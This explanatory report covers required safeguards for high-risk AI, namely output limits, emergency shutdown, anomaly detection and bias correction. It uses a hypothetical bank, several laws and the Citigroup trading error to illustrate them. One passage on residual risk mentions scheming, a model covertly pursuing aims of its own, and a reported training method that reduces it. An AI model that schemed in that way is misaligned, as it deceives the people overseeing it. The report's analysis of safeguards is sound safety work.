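# Required safeguards for high-risk AI after a risk assessment: output limits, emergency shutdown, anomaly detection and bias correction

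## What a required safeguard is and how it follows from a risk assessment

A required safeguard is a control that a law or regulator requires an organisation to put on an AI system because the system could do serious harm. The requirement normally follows from a risk assessment, in which assessors work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The organisation then adds a control that makes the harm less likely or less severe. Few controls remove a risk completely, so somebody has to accept the risk that remains.

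A high-risk AI system is one that a law or an assessment classes as a system whose failure could seriously harm health, safety or rights. The provider builds or sells the system, the deployer uses it, and one organisation can be both. Regulators can use four main kinds of control while such a system is in use: output limits, emergency shutdown, anomaly detection and bias filters.

A hypothetical bank uses an AI system to score 100,000 loan applications a year, about 400 each working day. The system approves or declines most of them automatically and can pass cases to staff. If it fails, people can lose money or miss out on a loan they should have had, but no one's life is at risk.

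### From hazard to residual risk

Most of the vocabulary is older than modern AI and comes from product safety. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The assessor first identifies who will use the product, what it is for and how people will predictably misuse it, and then lists the hazards at every stage of its life. At the bank, one hazard is that the system trusts whatever income an applicant enters. If an applicant types an extra zero, the resulting harm is a loan she cannot repay.

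ISO/IEC define harm as injury to health or damage to property or the environment, which is too narrow for a bank because it excludes unfair loan refusals. An assessor of loan decisions needs the wider list of AI harms in *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes threats to civil liberties and rights.

A failure is also different from a harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this distinction as the basis for a proposed method of deciding whether an AI system may go into use. If staff spot the extra zero before any money moves, the system has failed but nobody has been harmed. An assessor who looks only for malfunctions will miss the harm a system can cause while working exactly as its designers intended, for instance by declining applicants from a district where past borrowers often defaulted.

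Next comes the estimate. ISO/IEC treat risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends in turn on how exposed people are, how often the hazardous event occurs and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. Srivastava writes the expected loss from one kind of failure as a product:

E[L | A] = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]

Here A is the system as the deployer has configured it, including the model and its data, permissions and safeguards. F is a failure in one application, H is the event that the failure ends in harm after the controls have acted, S is the severity of that harm, and L is the resulting loss. The equation follows from the rules of conditional probability, but the value of each factor needs its own evidence. Controls mostly reduce the middle factor, the chance that a failure ends in harm, although some also cap the severity.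 For example, a ceiling on loan size limits the worst loss even if it prevents no mistakes.

This arithmetic works only where severity has a real scale, such as dollars or hours of outage, and Srivastava leaves other harms out of the sum. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) review risk management for the most capable general-purpose models in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They list discrimination and human-rights harms among those that are hard to estimate clearly, even in qualitative terms, and warn that scores can create a false sense of precision. The bank can estimate the cost of its bad loans fairly well but can hardly put a figure on the harm from unfair refusals, so a single total would tend to hide that harm.

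If the risk is too high to tolerate, the organisation adds a control and estimates the risk again, repeating this until the risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC tell drafters to watch for controls that replace one risk with another. For example, passing every doubtful application to staff would prevent some wrong refusals, but it might leave people waiting weeks for money they need now. Srivastava would credit a safeguard only once someone has shown that it works under realistic failure. He also classes a system by its inherent consequence, meaning the harm it could do without controls. Otherwise a bank could cite its safeguards as a reason to scrutinise them less.

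Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a "safe" product still carries some risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use, gives the example of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported that a training method could cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The remaining risk may be residual risk that the developer accepts.

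NIST sets no level of tolerable risk and leaves the choice to organisations, within whatever laws and sector rules apply. The EU's AI Act requires providers to judge the residual risk acceptable, but van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acceptable Misalignment* that the Act does not fully settle how they should reach that judgment. In aviation, by contrast, Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

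Judging whether a residual risk is acceptable is awkward because the organisation that accepts it is often not the one that bears it. The bank's managers, for example, accept the risk of errors that affect applicants. Van Lier and colleagues, who write about robots that keep learning after release, argue that a residual risk is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to revision. To judge whether it is limited, they consider the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks add up, as well as likelihood and severity. Whether it is justified depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain redress. By that standard, customers' continued applications to the bank are weak evidence that the risk is acceptable, since they may not know how the bank decides or may have nowhere else to borrow.

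The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, warns that material risk can persist even after rigorous validation. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. When an urgent business need forces a bank to start sooner, the agencies suggest extra controls, such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, but it covers conventional statistical loan models. If an organisation cannot reduce a risk to an acceptable level, NIST advises it to halt development and deployment safely until it can.

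Monitoring is the last step, and it can show that the risk estimate needs revising. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that tests in controlled settings before release cannot account for the dynamics of real use. Monitoring therefore has to confirm that the system works as expected in use, track unforeseen outputs, and detect unexpected effects of using it in a new or changing context. If the bank tested its model on applicants from a good economic year and then uses it in a recession, the relation between income and repayment shifts, and the old risk estimate no longer describes the system in use. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and tying it to one configuration, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depended on the altered part. He has not tested empirically whether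 his method leads to better decisions.

### The order of preference among controls

Safety engineers rank some controls above others. ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. A protective feature inherent in the product is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may ignore instructions. The *Hierarchy of Controls* for workplaces, published by the CDC, the US public health agency, has five levels: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls such as training, and personal protective equipment. The first three rank higher because they need little human effort to work.

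The bank could apply the same order. It could first design the system to have no authority over loans secured on an applicant's home, which rules out automatic errors in those cases. For the remaining loans, it could add a protective control, such as a separate program that blocks automatic approvals above a fixed sum. Finally, it could train its staff and tell applicants how to challenge a decision.

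This order is often harder to follow once a system has been built. According to the CDC, elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is still in development, but they can be the hardest to fit into an existing one. A regulator who assesses a finished system will therefore often require protective controls, because redesign is no longer cheap.

This ranking is harder to apply to AI than to machine guards. The closest equivalent to safe design for a general-purpose model is filtering dangerous material out of its training data, and Ziosi and colleagues found uneven evidence that this works. Filtering may leave a model durably ignorant of complex scientific subjects, but it does less to prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Methods that remove an ability after training suppress it in most situations, but determined users can restore it.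 The ranking is therefore a sensible starting presumption for AI, but a high rank does not guarantee that a safeguard is strong. Removing a permission is probably more reliable than trying to change what a model has learned. Srivastava similarly requires every limit on a system's actions to rest on a mechanism that does not depend on the model's output.

Output limits and anomaly detection belong in the protective tier. ISO/IEC list emergency stop equipment as a complementary measure, added where design and guards may not be enough. A bias filter that changes the training data is a design measure, while one that adjusts finished decisions is closer to a guard.

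### The four controls and where they act

| Control | What it does | Where it acts | A harm it addresses at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Blocks, changes or withholds what the system would otherwise produce | On a single output, before it leaves | A borrower receives a loan far larger than she can repay |
| Anomaly detection | Automatically compares inputs, outputs or behaviour with what is expected, and raises an alarm when they differ | Mostly across many cases | A data supplier changes its format, and the system declines hundreds of sound applicants |
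| Bias filter | Changes data, training or decisions to reduce unjustified differences between groups | Across many outputs, compared by group | Equally creditworthy applicants from one group get fewer loans |
| Emergency shutdown | Stops the system or cuts its access quickly | On the whole system | A faulty update keeps producing wrong decisions while engineers look for the cause |

What a control can catch depends on where in the process it acts. An output limit checks one application at a time, so all 400 decisions in a day could pass it even if the system had declined every applicant. Anomaly detection can pick up that pattern, but usually only after some of the letters have gone out, and a person or another program still has to respond to the alarm. One refusal rarely reveals bias, so the bank has to compare approval rates or errors across groups. It also has to judge which differences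 are unjustified, and statistics alone cannot determine that.

Emergency shutdown, or a "kill switch", is the least selective of the four safeguards because it stops good decisions along with bad ones. It needs a safe state, which is the condition the system must reach so that stopping causes no new harm. It also needs a fallback to take over the work, such as staff, a simpler program or an earlier version. At the bank, a sensible safe state would hold undecided applications in a queue, because declining them all by default would cause the harm the bank was trying to prevent.

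Organisations combine controls because each one misses some problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current techniques as flawed but much stronger when combined. Combining them helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If the bank's output limit and its anomaly detector both rely on the same mistyped income, both may fail to stop the loan.

### Two kinds of error

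Suppose the bank's output limit sends every application above $50,000 to staff. A surgeon who asks for $60,000 and could easily repay it has to wait for a human decision. This is a false positive, meaning a block or an alarm where nothing was wrong. If the system approves $40,000 for an applicant who earns $15,000 a year, the limit has missed a case it was meant to catch, which is a false negative.

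Lowering the limit to $30,000 would catch the second applicant but delay many more people like the first. Most safeguards involve this kind of trade-off, and the two errors tend to affect different people. Here, false positives take up staff time and delay sound borrowers, while a false negative can leave someone in debt for years. If an anomaly detector raises too many false alarms, staff also learn to ignore it. With emergency shutdown, a false positive stops lending for everyone, and a false negative leaves a broken system running. No threshold is neutral, because whoever picks it is deciding which mistake matters more. That choice should be part of accepting the residual risk, although in practice it may fall to an engineer.

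### Specifying, testing and verifying

A regulator who requires a safeguard needs a way to tell whether the organisation has supplied it. That starts with a specification, a written statement of what the safeguard must do, precise enough that someone could show the safeguard doesn't meet it. "The system must lend responsibly" is too vague for that. Srivastava gives a better model in his example of an AI agent that handles refunds, where a check on the server rejects refunds over the limit regardless of what the model writes. For the bank, the specification would be that the server refuses any automatic approval above $50,000, whatever the score.

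Testing means running the safeguard on chosen cases and recording what happens. The bank's engineers might submit applications for $49,999, $50,000 and $50,001, one with the amount in the wrong currency, and one while the server is overloaded. Verification is broader and means using evidence to check that the safeguard meets its specification. That evidence includes test results, a code review, records of live decisions and proof that the tested version is the one in use. Passing tests is weak evidence if an employee can switch the limit off without leaving a trace.

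A safeguard can meet its specification and still fail to reduce the risk. ISO/IEC ask for guidance on validating whether risk reduction measures are effective, which is separate from verifying that they match their description. The $50,000 limit, for example, could work exactly as specified and still allow a $40,000 loan to the applicant who earns $15,000. More testing of the limit would not help her, so the bank would have to go back to the hazard and write a rule that ties the size of the loan to an income it has checked.

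## How laws turn an assessed risk into a required control

Suppose the bank's risk assessment finds that mistyped incomes lead to loans people cannot repay. What the bank must do next depends on the law's wording. The law can require the bank to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by whatever method it chooses. It can also tie a fixed list of measures to a risk score, set minimum practices for a whole group of users, or set conditions for a single type of product. The EU, Canada, the White House and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have each taken one of these approaches.

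### An open duty: Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a provider selling the bank's system in the EU would have to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online text that includes the amendments of July 2026, requires the provider first to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must then estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, evaluate any others that appear in data collected after release, and adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures.

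Article 9 sets an order of preference rather than prescribing particular controls: design as far as is technically feasible, then mitigation and control measures, then information and training for deployers. This order closely follows the ISO/IEC ranking. For the mistyped incomes, a design fix might be to take income from payroll records and remove the box where applicants type it. If some applicants have no payroll record, a server check could tie the size of the loan to the income staff have confirmed, and a warning in the manual would be the last option.

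The Act requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, so the bank's provider could not justify a serious risk of unfair refusals by pointing to a very low risk of bad loans.

The scope of the duty is open to argument. It covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider could cite that word against an expensive redesign, while a regulator could answer that the design clause mentions technical feasibility but not cost. The step on adopting measures also refers back only to risks from intended use, whereas a later paragraph covers all the risks identified and evaluated. The broader reading is probably safer for a provider, because misuse such as an applicant inflating her income is foreseeable.

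Testing makes the open duty more concrete. Before the system goes on the market or into service, the provider must test it against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Fixing the threshold first prevents the provider from deciding, after seeing the results, that they are good enough. For example, a provider might commit to letting through fewer than 1% of applications with a tenfold error in income. To show that with 95% confidence, it would need to test about 299 randomly chosen applications with such an error and miss none, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. Article 9 does not specify whether the threshold should be 1%, 5% or 0.1%.

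Other articles of the Act are more specific. They include rules on bias in data, and the European Commission's *Article 14* provides for a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring. The later date covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

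The amendments may also narrow the duty for some products. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new clause that allows the application of Articles 9 to 15 to be limited where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements are affected.

### A list tied to a score: Canada's directive

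Canada's federal government takes much of this judgment away from the organisation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete a questionnaire before it uses a system to make or support decisions about people. The answers determine an impact level from I to IV, and an appendix lists the requirements for each level. Level I decisions usually have brief, reversible effects, while Level IV decisions often have irreversible ones. The directive binds federal institutions, so it would apply to a federal loan programme but not to a private bank.

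The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, on topics including the algorithm, the data and how reversible the decision is. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
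|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
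| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |
| Monitoring of outcomes | On a schedule | On a schedule | On a schedule | On a schedule |

The requirements in the table come from the 2023 text. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The 2026 version of the assessment tool still ties the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement to a system's level. The same monitoring duty applies at every level, although the tool suggests reassessing Level III and IV systems more often. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

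The step from Level II to Level III matters most to the person affected, because from Level III up a human must make the final decision. The 15% deduction can move a system from Level III down to Level II. Suppose a loan system scores 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. If the department scores 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the system's risk score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, and it may make the final decision without a human. With 61 mitigation points, it would get no deduction. A system that gets the deduction reaches Level IV only if its raw score is at least about 90% of the maximum.

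Srivastava's proposal, by contrast, would class a system by the harm it could do without its safeguards. Canada's method rewards departments for planning protections early, but it bases the credit on their answers to questions about those protections, before anyone has seen them work. Officials using the tool are also told to select the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This seems a mistake, since a department that knows little about its own system can get a lower risk score than one that has investigated it.

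A system rated at a low level is exempt from many of the controls. The Government of Canada rated one machine-learning tool, which sorts work for employment-insurance officers, at Level I, so the directive required neither an expert review nor direct human involvement. The rating may well be right, and the department listed random manual checks as an extra precaution. But a claimant whose case the tool ranks low could wait longer for money, so it matters how officials answered the questionnaire that set the level.

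The 2023 text also has a row on continuity, which at higher levels requires recovery plans in case the system becomes unavailable. This is the closest the appendix comes to requiring a fallback. The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), remove that row. The draft would also have required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and every staff override, and to use the findings to correct the system.

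### Minimum practices: the White House memorandum

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. It applies the same seven practices to high-impact systems without scoring their risk.

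OMB defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that AI used for any of 15 listed purposes, including federal loans, medical diagnosis and the control of vehicles, is high-impact. An official who disagrees has to explain why in writing, which should make risky systems harder to overlook.

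Before using such a system, the agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight. It must also offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. If a supplier withholds its code and data, the agency can test the system by sending queries and recording the answers.

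Two of the report's four controls, anomaly detection and emergency shutdown, appear here in some form. Monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its context. The agency must also ensure that the AI has a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency whose existing practices include no fail-safe could read that phrase as an exemption.

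The memorandum's rules on noncompliance are much firmer. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Stopping the system removes the source of the risk more directly than a fine does. The requirement also gives agencies a reason to keep a fallback ready, because an agency that has dismissed its loan officers may be unable to stop its loan system safely.

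An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it each year, and the agency must publish a summary as far as the law allows. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, although they should still follow the practices where practicable. The practices do not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems. Vought specifies that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a rejected loan applicant could not rely on it in court.

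### Conditions for one product: the FDA's special controls

The FDA can be more specific because it writes rules for one type of device at a time. It places moderate-risk devices in Class II. When the rules common to all devices are not enough to ensure that a type of Class II device is safe and effective, the agency adds "special controls", which are conditions that every product of that type must meet.

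One FDA rule covers automated insulin controllers, whether or not they use machine learning. This software reads a patient's glucose level from a sensor, calculates a dose and signals a connected pump to deliver it. Too much insulin can kill a patient within hours, and the patient may be asleep when the pump delivers it.

The conditions follow from the ways this device can fail. The manufacturer must specify which sensors and pumps may connect to the controller and explain how it will ensure they perform well enough. It must show that treatment stays safe when the connection drops and when it returns. It must also supply clinical data that represent the intended patients and a study showing that those patients can use the device safely. A traceability analysis links each hazard to a control and to evidence that the control works in the final design. The bank's equivalent would be a document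 linking the mistyped income to the server check and its test results.

But the controller rule sets no maximum dose, and several of its clauses require evidence that the FDA considers "appropriate". A separate rule sets numerical accuracy requirements for the glucose sensors that send readings to these controllers. The FDA can make the controller rule less specific because its staff review the evidence before the product goes on sale. Article 9 also relies on the word "appropriate", but the provider first decides what is appropriate, and for many systems no outside body reviews that decision before sale.

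This approach requires a regulator with enough expert staff and a product whose use is narrow enough to describe. It would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that both drafts letters and screens loan applications than to an insulin controller, which has a single function.

### Colorado and South Korea in late 2026

Colorado dropped an open-ended duty before putting it into practice. Its 2024 AI Act would have required users of high-risk systems to manage their risks and take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to the law firm DLA Piper (*Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

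The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists its requirements. Developers must document a tool's intended uses and known limitations, and both developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. Deployers must tell people that they are dealing with such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review.

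These rights would help an applicant whom the bank refused because her income was missing a zero, but probably not the applicant whose income had an extra zero, because the system approved her loan and she has no adverse decision to contest. The summary lists no output limit, shutdown mechanism, anomaly detector or bias filter. The law also exempts some organisations to the extent that they comply with other legal duties, so a bank might fall partly outside it.

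*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reported that, as of 20 November 2026, the new law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had warned in May that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The state's attorney general was still working on the detailed rules in October. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation before suing.

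South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It classes AI used in areas such as health care, hiring and loan screening as "high-impact". Operators of these systems must have a risk management plan, a user protection plan and human supervision. They must also explain results as far as is technically feasible and keep documents showing what they did. The Act is closer to Article 9 than to Canada's table because it requires a risk management plan but leaves most of the plan's contents to the operator and government guidance. Before the Act took effect, the government said it would delay fines for at least a year, so companies have faced little immediate financial penalty in 2026 for failing to meet these legal duties.

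### Open duties against precise ones

An open duty can cover a hazard that nobody foresaw when the law passed. If the bank replaces its scoring model with an AI agent that negotiates loan terms by chat, Article 9 still requires the provider to look for new risks and address them. A rule that only capped the size of automatic loans would not cover an agent that misleads borrowers about interest rates.

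An inspector can check within minutes whether a Canadian department published its expert review and obtained Treasury Board approval. Enforcing Article 9 is harder. If a provider tolerated a 5% miss rate, the inspector has to argue that 5% was unacceptable for this kind of lending, against a company that knows the system far better than she does. Two providers could choose very different thresholds and both claim to comply. Technical standards may narrow that gap. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* lists the presumption of conformity among the EU model's distinctive features. Under this presumption, a provider that follows a recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

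Companies also object to vagueness, at least when it leaves them exposed. In Colorado, the attorney general's office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the new law. Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this promise is not binding and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations pressed for stronger rules in the same consultation.

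Organizations can easily meet precise duties without reducing the risk. The 2023 Canadian text requires a department to consult an expert and publish the review or a summary before launch, but the peer-review clause does not require the department to fix the problems the expert finds. If a rule requires a human to make the final decision, a person who approves 400 loan decisions a day without reading them can still meet it. In Colorado, a lender could send every notice on time and keep refusing sound applicants from one district, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

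Precise rules can become outdated, some more readily than others. China's numerical tests for the filters on generative AI may need frequent revision as models and misuse change. How quickly a rule can be updated depends largely on who can amend it, and officials who can update a rule quickly can also weaken it quickly. Canada's directive calls for a review every two years, and the government amended it in 2021, 2023 and 2025. OMB can replace a memorandum without Congress, and M-25-21 replaced one from 2024 that also had risk assessments, safeguards for high-impact systems and waivers, as the Federation of American Scientists describes. The EU, by contrast, needed new legislation just to move its dates.

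There is little evidence on which approach prevents more harm. The EU's high-risk duties have not yet taken effect and Colorado's 2024 law never did, so nobody can compare their results with Canada's. Canada has the longest record because its rules have applied to new systems since April 2020. Even there, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed signed compliance reports to increase and verify compliance, which suggests that a checklist also needs enforcement.

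The better rules seem to leave the choice of technology open but specify the evidence required. For example, Article 9 requires thresholds to be set in advance, and M-25-21 requires a named person's signature and an end to the use of any system that does not comply. For the mistyped incomes, a regulator could let the bank choose its own control but require a written failure limit, dated test results and the name of the manager who accepted the remaining risk. If the bank missed its own limit, it would have to return those loan decisions to staff until it had fixed the fault.

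## Limits on decisions and actions: fixed bounds, backup controllers and referral to staff

A written failure limit has no effect until a program enforces it on each decision. For a system that outputs a number, a decision or a movement, engineers can set a fixed bound, such as the bank's $50,000 ceiling on automatic approvals. They can also switch to a simpler backup controller when the system nears a dangerous state, or let the system decide only the cases it is likely to get right and send the rest to staff. Fixed bounds are the easiest to inspect, and financial regulators already require them.

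### Fixed bounds and who can override them

A range check rejects a value that cannot be right, such as a negative income. A value cap rejects one that is possible but too large, and a rate limit restricts how many actions the system can take in a given time. Multiplying the cap by the rate limit gives the maximum exposure in that time. The bank receives about 50 applications an hour and might normally approve half of them. If its server halts after 40 automatic approvals in an hour, and no loan can exceed $50,000, the bank can lend at most $2 million under a faulty update that approves everybody before someone has to investigate.

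Stock trading has the most developed rules of this kind. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) covers brokers with direct access to a trading venue. A broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that exceed "appropriate" price or size limits or look like duplicates. The rule gives no amounts and focuses on who is responsible. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

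Article 15 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and maximums for an order's value and volume and for the number of messages sent to the market. After a set number of repeated executions, a throttle must disable the trading system until a designated employee turns it back on. As under the US rule, firms set the numbers themselves.

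The strength of a limit depends on who can override it. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, distinguishes two kinds of block on trading orders in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A hard block stops the order, and neither the trader nor the trading desk can override it, while a soft block displays a warning that the trader can dismiss. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft ones at lower thresholds. It also recommends making soft blocks take some effort to dismiss, for instance by having the trader retype the order details.

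Sometimes a firm has a good reason to send an order that its hard block has stopped. Article 15 allows this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The bank could treat the surgeon who wants $60,000 the same way, documenting one exception and keeping the ceiling for everyone else.

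People and programs can also get round a cap by splitting a large action into small ones. Trading algorithms routinely split a big "parent" order into many "child" orders to avoid moving the price. ESMA therefore expects value and volume limits on the parent order and on each child order, plus a running check on the total. If the bank's system doesn't track a total for each borrower, it could approve two $40,000 loans to the same person, because each is below the $50,000 ceiling.

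### Citigroup's mistaken trade

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. Although a person made the error, the order went through the kind of automated limits that a regulator might require for an AI system. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, describes what happened to the 349 orders in the basket.

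| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended by further controls after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4bn |

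The trader had several chances to notice the error. One field on the screen calculated the basket's value by multiplying the units by the index price, but the price feed was down, and the software used −1 as the price. The trader saw the expected figure, −58,000,000, and did not check the other fields, which displayed the true total.

Then a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK regulator for the soundness of banks, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could override all the soft ones at once without reading them, and did so. One soft block compared the whole basket with a $100 million limit. It triggered, but because the price data was missing, its message read only that the total "cannot be found". A last box displayed the remaining total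 of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but its London desk had none. London's main value limit was $2 billion for each stock, so a basket spread evenly over 349 stocks could reach $698 billion without triggering it. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million, which alone would still allow a basket of about $87 billion, and added a $4 billion hard block on the whole basket. That is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a smaller error could pass unless another control stopped it, such as the new hard block on orders that are large compared with a stock's usual daily trading.

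Spreading out the sales probably limited the damage more than the warnings did. The trading algorithm was selling gradually over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more orders. ESMA now expects firms to record how often each limit triggers, and to test limits before use, after major changes and after any event that suggests they are not working. The PRA also criticised Citigroup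 for testing each system separately, which could not show what happened to an order as it moved between them.

The most direct lesson for AI systems from the missing price data is that a limit should block an action if it cannot work out the value it is supposed to check. If the bank's link to payroll records fails, for example, its server should refuse automatic approval rather than use the income the applicant typed. These problems persist. In November 2026 the FCA warned wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after finding failures that led to unintended positions, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*.

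### Backup controllers

A fixed bound on one value doesn't reflect where the system is heading. A warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second may be within its speed limit and still be too close to a shelf to stop. Runtime assurance addresses this by pairing a complex controller, which may be impossible to verify fully, with a simple, verified backup. ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for using this method in aircraft.

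*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common version, the Simplex architecture. A monitor checks whether the system is about to break a safety constraint. If it is, a switch replaces the complex controller with the backup. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, while the complex controller can be a neural network, complicated software or a human pilot.

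The difficult part is deciding when to switch. If the switch comes too late, the backup takes over a system that nothing can save. Engineers therefore define a set R of recoverable states, meaning states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. Let x be the current state and Δ the time until the monitor's next chance to act, including any delay in handing over. The complex controller may stay in charge only while

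Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, Δ) contains every state the system could get into during that time, whatever the complex controller does. Once any of those states falls outside R, the backup takes over.

Suppose the robot cannot go faster than 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop from top speed. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the backup must brake once an obstacle is less than 2.2 metres away.

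To trust this arrangement, engineers must prove that the robot starts in a recoverable state and that, from any recoverable state, the backup can keep the robot safe. They must also prove that the monitor's prediction covers everything the robot could do between checks, allowing for sensor errors, and that the switch works. The robot then stays safe because, at each check, either every state it could reach next is recoverable, or the backup takes over while the robot is still in a recoverable state. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller's reasoning, which makes the method attractive for machine learning.

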